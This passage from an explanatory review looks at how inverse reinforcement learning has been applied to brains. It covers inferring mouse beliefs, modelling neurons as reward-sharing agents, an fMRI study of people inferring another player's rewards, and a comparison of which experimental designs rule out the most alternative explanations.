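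Suppose a feeder refills with a probability of 0.2 each second, but a mouse believes the probability is 0.1. Ten seconds after emptying it, the mouse thinks there is a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent chance of finding food. The real chance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent. Suppose also that food has a reward of 1 and the mouse returns as soon as the expected reward offsets the effort of the trip. If it returns after ten seconds, that effort is equivalent to a reward of −0.65. An analyst who assumed that the mouse knew the real refill probability would infer −0.89.

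A neural signal that represented the mouse's belief should rise along the curve 1 − 0.9ᵗ and drop whenever the mouse finds the feeder empty or eats the food. A correlation with that curve would be poor evidence on its own, because over the first ten seconds the mouse's belief has a correlation of 0.99 with both the real chance of food and elapsed time. The experimenter would have to change the task to make these three quantities less correlated, for example by teaching the mouse a different refill rate.

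Pitkow adds that finding a belief in the brain requires a second hypothesis, about how neurons represent it. Neurons could represent a probability, its logarithm or a series of samples, among other things. If a search fails, either the inferred belief or the assumed form of representation could be wrong. If researchers try many forms, one may fit by chance.

*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) tested inverse rational control on simulated agents that foraged imperfectly. The agents' "brain activity" came from artificial networks, whose workings the researchers could inspect. The method recovered the agents' assumptions and rewards, and the researchers could trace how the networks represented and updated the agents' beliefs. This shows that the approach can work when an agent acts rationally on a mistaken model and its beliefs are present in its network, but the simulations can't establish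 whether either condition holds for a mouse. In the 2021 interview, Pitkow said that the team was applying the method to worms, mice, monkeys and humans, and described the search for such beliefs in the brain as its next big endeavour.

### Treating neurons as agents

*Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* (Chalk, Tkacik and Marre, 2021) applies IRL to the neurons themselves. In its model, each neuron is an agent whose action is to fire or stay silent. All the neurons share a reward that depends on which neurons are firing and on any external input. This reward represents the function the circuit performs, such as encoding an image, and need not involve food or pleasure. The model also penalises each neuron for the information its firing carries about the rest of the network and the input.

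For a network without external input, the inferred reward has a simple form. Apart from its scale and an added constant, it is

r(σ) = Σ ln(p(σᵢ | the other neurons) / p(σᵢ)), summing over the neurons i

where σ is the state of the network and σᵢ says whether neuron i is firing. Suppose there are two neurons, each of which fires half the time, and they are in the same state 90 per cent of the time. When they agree, the reward is 2 ln(0.9/0.5) = 1.18. When they disagree, it is 2 ln(0.1/0.5) = −3.22. The analyst would conclude that the circuit's function is to keep the two neurons in agreement.

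The conclusion depends on assuming that the neurons behave optimally and that the analyst has included all their inputs. If both neurons were responding to an unrecorded third neuron, they would agree just as often, and the formula would still return a reward for agreement. Chalk and colleagues say the problem generally has a unique solution when information carries a penalty, but only if the reward depends on the state and not separately on the action.

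Chalk and colleagues tested the method on simulated networks with known rewards. One network of eight neurons learned to fire exactly two spikes for one input and six for another. The method recovered this rule from the network's activity without assuming what form the reward took. Larger networks are much harder to analyse because the number of possible states doubles with each added neuron, from 256 for eight neurons to more than a billion for 30.

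For larger networks the researchers used an approximation that no longer gave a unique reward without further assumptions. They tried three such assumptions in a network of 12 neurons. All three gave rewards that fitted the true one reasonably well, but only two predicted how the network would respond when information was penalised more heavily. The third assumption was that the reward depended only on how many neurons were firing. In a real circuit the true reward would be unknown, so predicting the effect of a change would be the more useful test.

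The method makes predictions of this kind, such as how the remaining neurons should adjust after one dies. Chalk and colleagues acknowledge that real circuits might adapt only partly. If so, a wrong prediction would not necessarily mean that the inferred reward was wrong.

### Do people infer other people's rewards?

In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) asked instead whether the brain performs something like IRL when one person watches another. They scanned 43 people watching someone else choose between slot machines. Each machine gave one of three foods, with probabilities that nobody had been told. The participants never saw which food came out, but knew that the other player did. On a third of trials, the participants chose a machine for themselves, and could win a real food from one of these choices.

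Participants had already learned the food preferences of two other players, one with tastes similar to their own and one with nearly opposite tastes. They believed the players were real people, but both were computer programs. Participants knew what each player wanted and had to work out what the machines delivered, which is the reverse of the analyst's usual task in the animal studies.

Participants could do well in this task by copying the similar player and doing the opposite of what the dissimilar player did. Collette and colleagues tested this strategy among other models, but a model in which participants inferred the hidden foods explained their choices better in almost every case. The clearest difference was in how often participants chose the middle-ranked machine after watching the dissimilar player.

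In the scans, activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain, rose with how much the other player valued the chosen machine. This happened with both players. If the activity had reflected the participant's own tastes, it should have fallen when the dissimilar player chose a machine that the participant would dislike. The relationship was stronger in participants who learned better from the dissimilar player, with a correlation of 0.39. Other areas, including the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, responded more when a choice changed the inferred probabilities of the foods by a larger amount.

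Of the studies with real brain data, this one comes closest to controlling for action frequency. The copying model learns how often the player chooses each machine, so it should better fit activity in a brain area that only tracks those frequencies. In the front part of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the inference model fitted better. In reply to reviewers, Collette and colleagues said they ran the two models in separate analyses that differed only in which model's signal they included. The comparison therefore shows which model fits better, but not how much the inferred value explains after accounting for the copying model's signal.

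The reviewers also worried that Collette and colleagues were searching small regions chosen from their own laboratory's earlier work. The researchers then applied a standard correction across the whole brain, and their main results survived. The study is good evidence that people can represent what something is worth to someone else, but it doesn't test whether a reward that a scientist infers from a person's behaviour matches anything in that person's brain.

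### Which designs can rule out the most?

The correlational designs differ in which alternative explanations they can exclude. The table goes from the weakest to the strongest:

| Correlational design | What it can rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Compare average inferred rewards with an average brain signal (Wu and colleagues) | That behaviour and the signal are unrelated | The signal only tracks how common an action is |
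| Predict new behaviour from brain activity through a reward (*NeuRL*) | That direct prediction works equally well | The neurons prepare movements and have no role in reward |
| Compare rival models of the same signal (Collette and colleagues) | That a named rival, such as copying, explains the signal better | A rival that nobody tested |
| Predict beliefs from moment to moment, in a task that separates them from reality and elapsed time (inverse rational control) | That the signal only follows the real situation or the passage of time | The signal reflects something else that changes with the belief |

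The last of these is a design for future experiments, because *Rational thoughts in neural codes* used only simulated brain activity.

Unlike these correlations, interventions can show that a brain signal affects behaviour. Inhibiting neurons, as in *NeuRL*, shows that they influence the behaviour, but inhibiting many kinds of neuron could slow a rat's release. Inferring values again after removing neurons, as in the study of worms, is more specific because it can show which part of a strategy depends on them. The dopamine stimulation by Markowitz and colleagues rules out more alternative explanations than the other two. It used natural amounts of dopamine, targeted particular movements and changed how often the mice made them later, so dopamine cannot be merely a by-product of common movements.

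However, that experiment tested dopamine, not an inferred reward. Applying IRL to the behaviour after stimulation would not be enough to link them, because the targeted movement becomes more common and the method would probably assign it a higher reward whatever dopamine represents.

A better experiment would use brain activity to choose between rewards that fit the behaviour equally well, then test the choice by changing the environment. Suppose dopamine represents reward and is consistently higher when the animal in the two-state example stays in A than when it pushes through the door to B. This would favour values of f(B) above 1.54, which predict that the animal will push less than half the time once it has learned that the door is locked. If dopamine only reflected how often the animal takes each action, it would be higher for pushing, which the animal does 80 per cent of the time. The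 experimenter could write down the prediction from the dopamine recordings, then lock the door and count the pushes.
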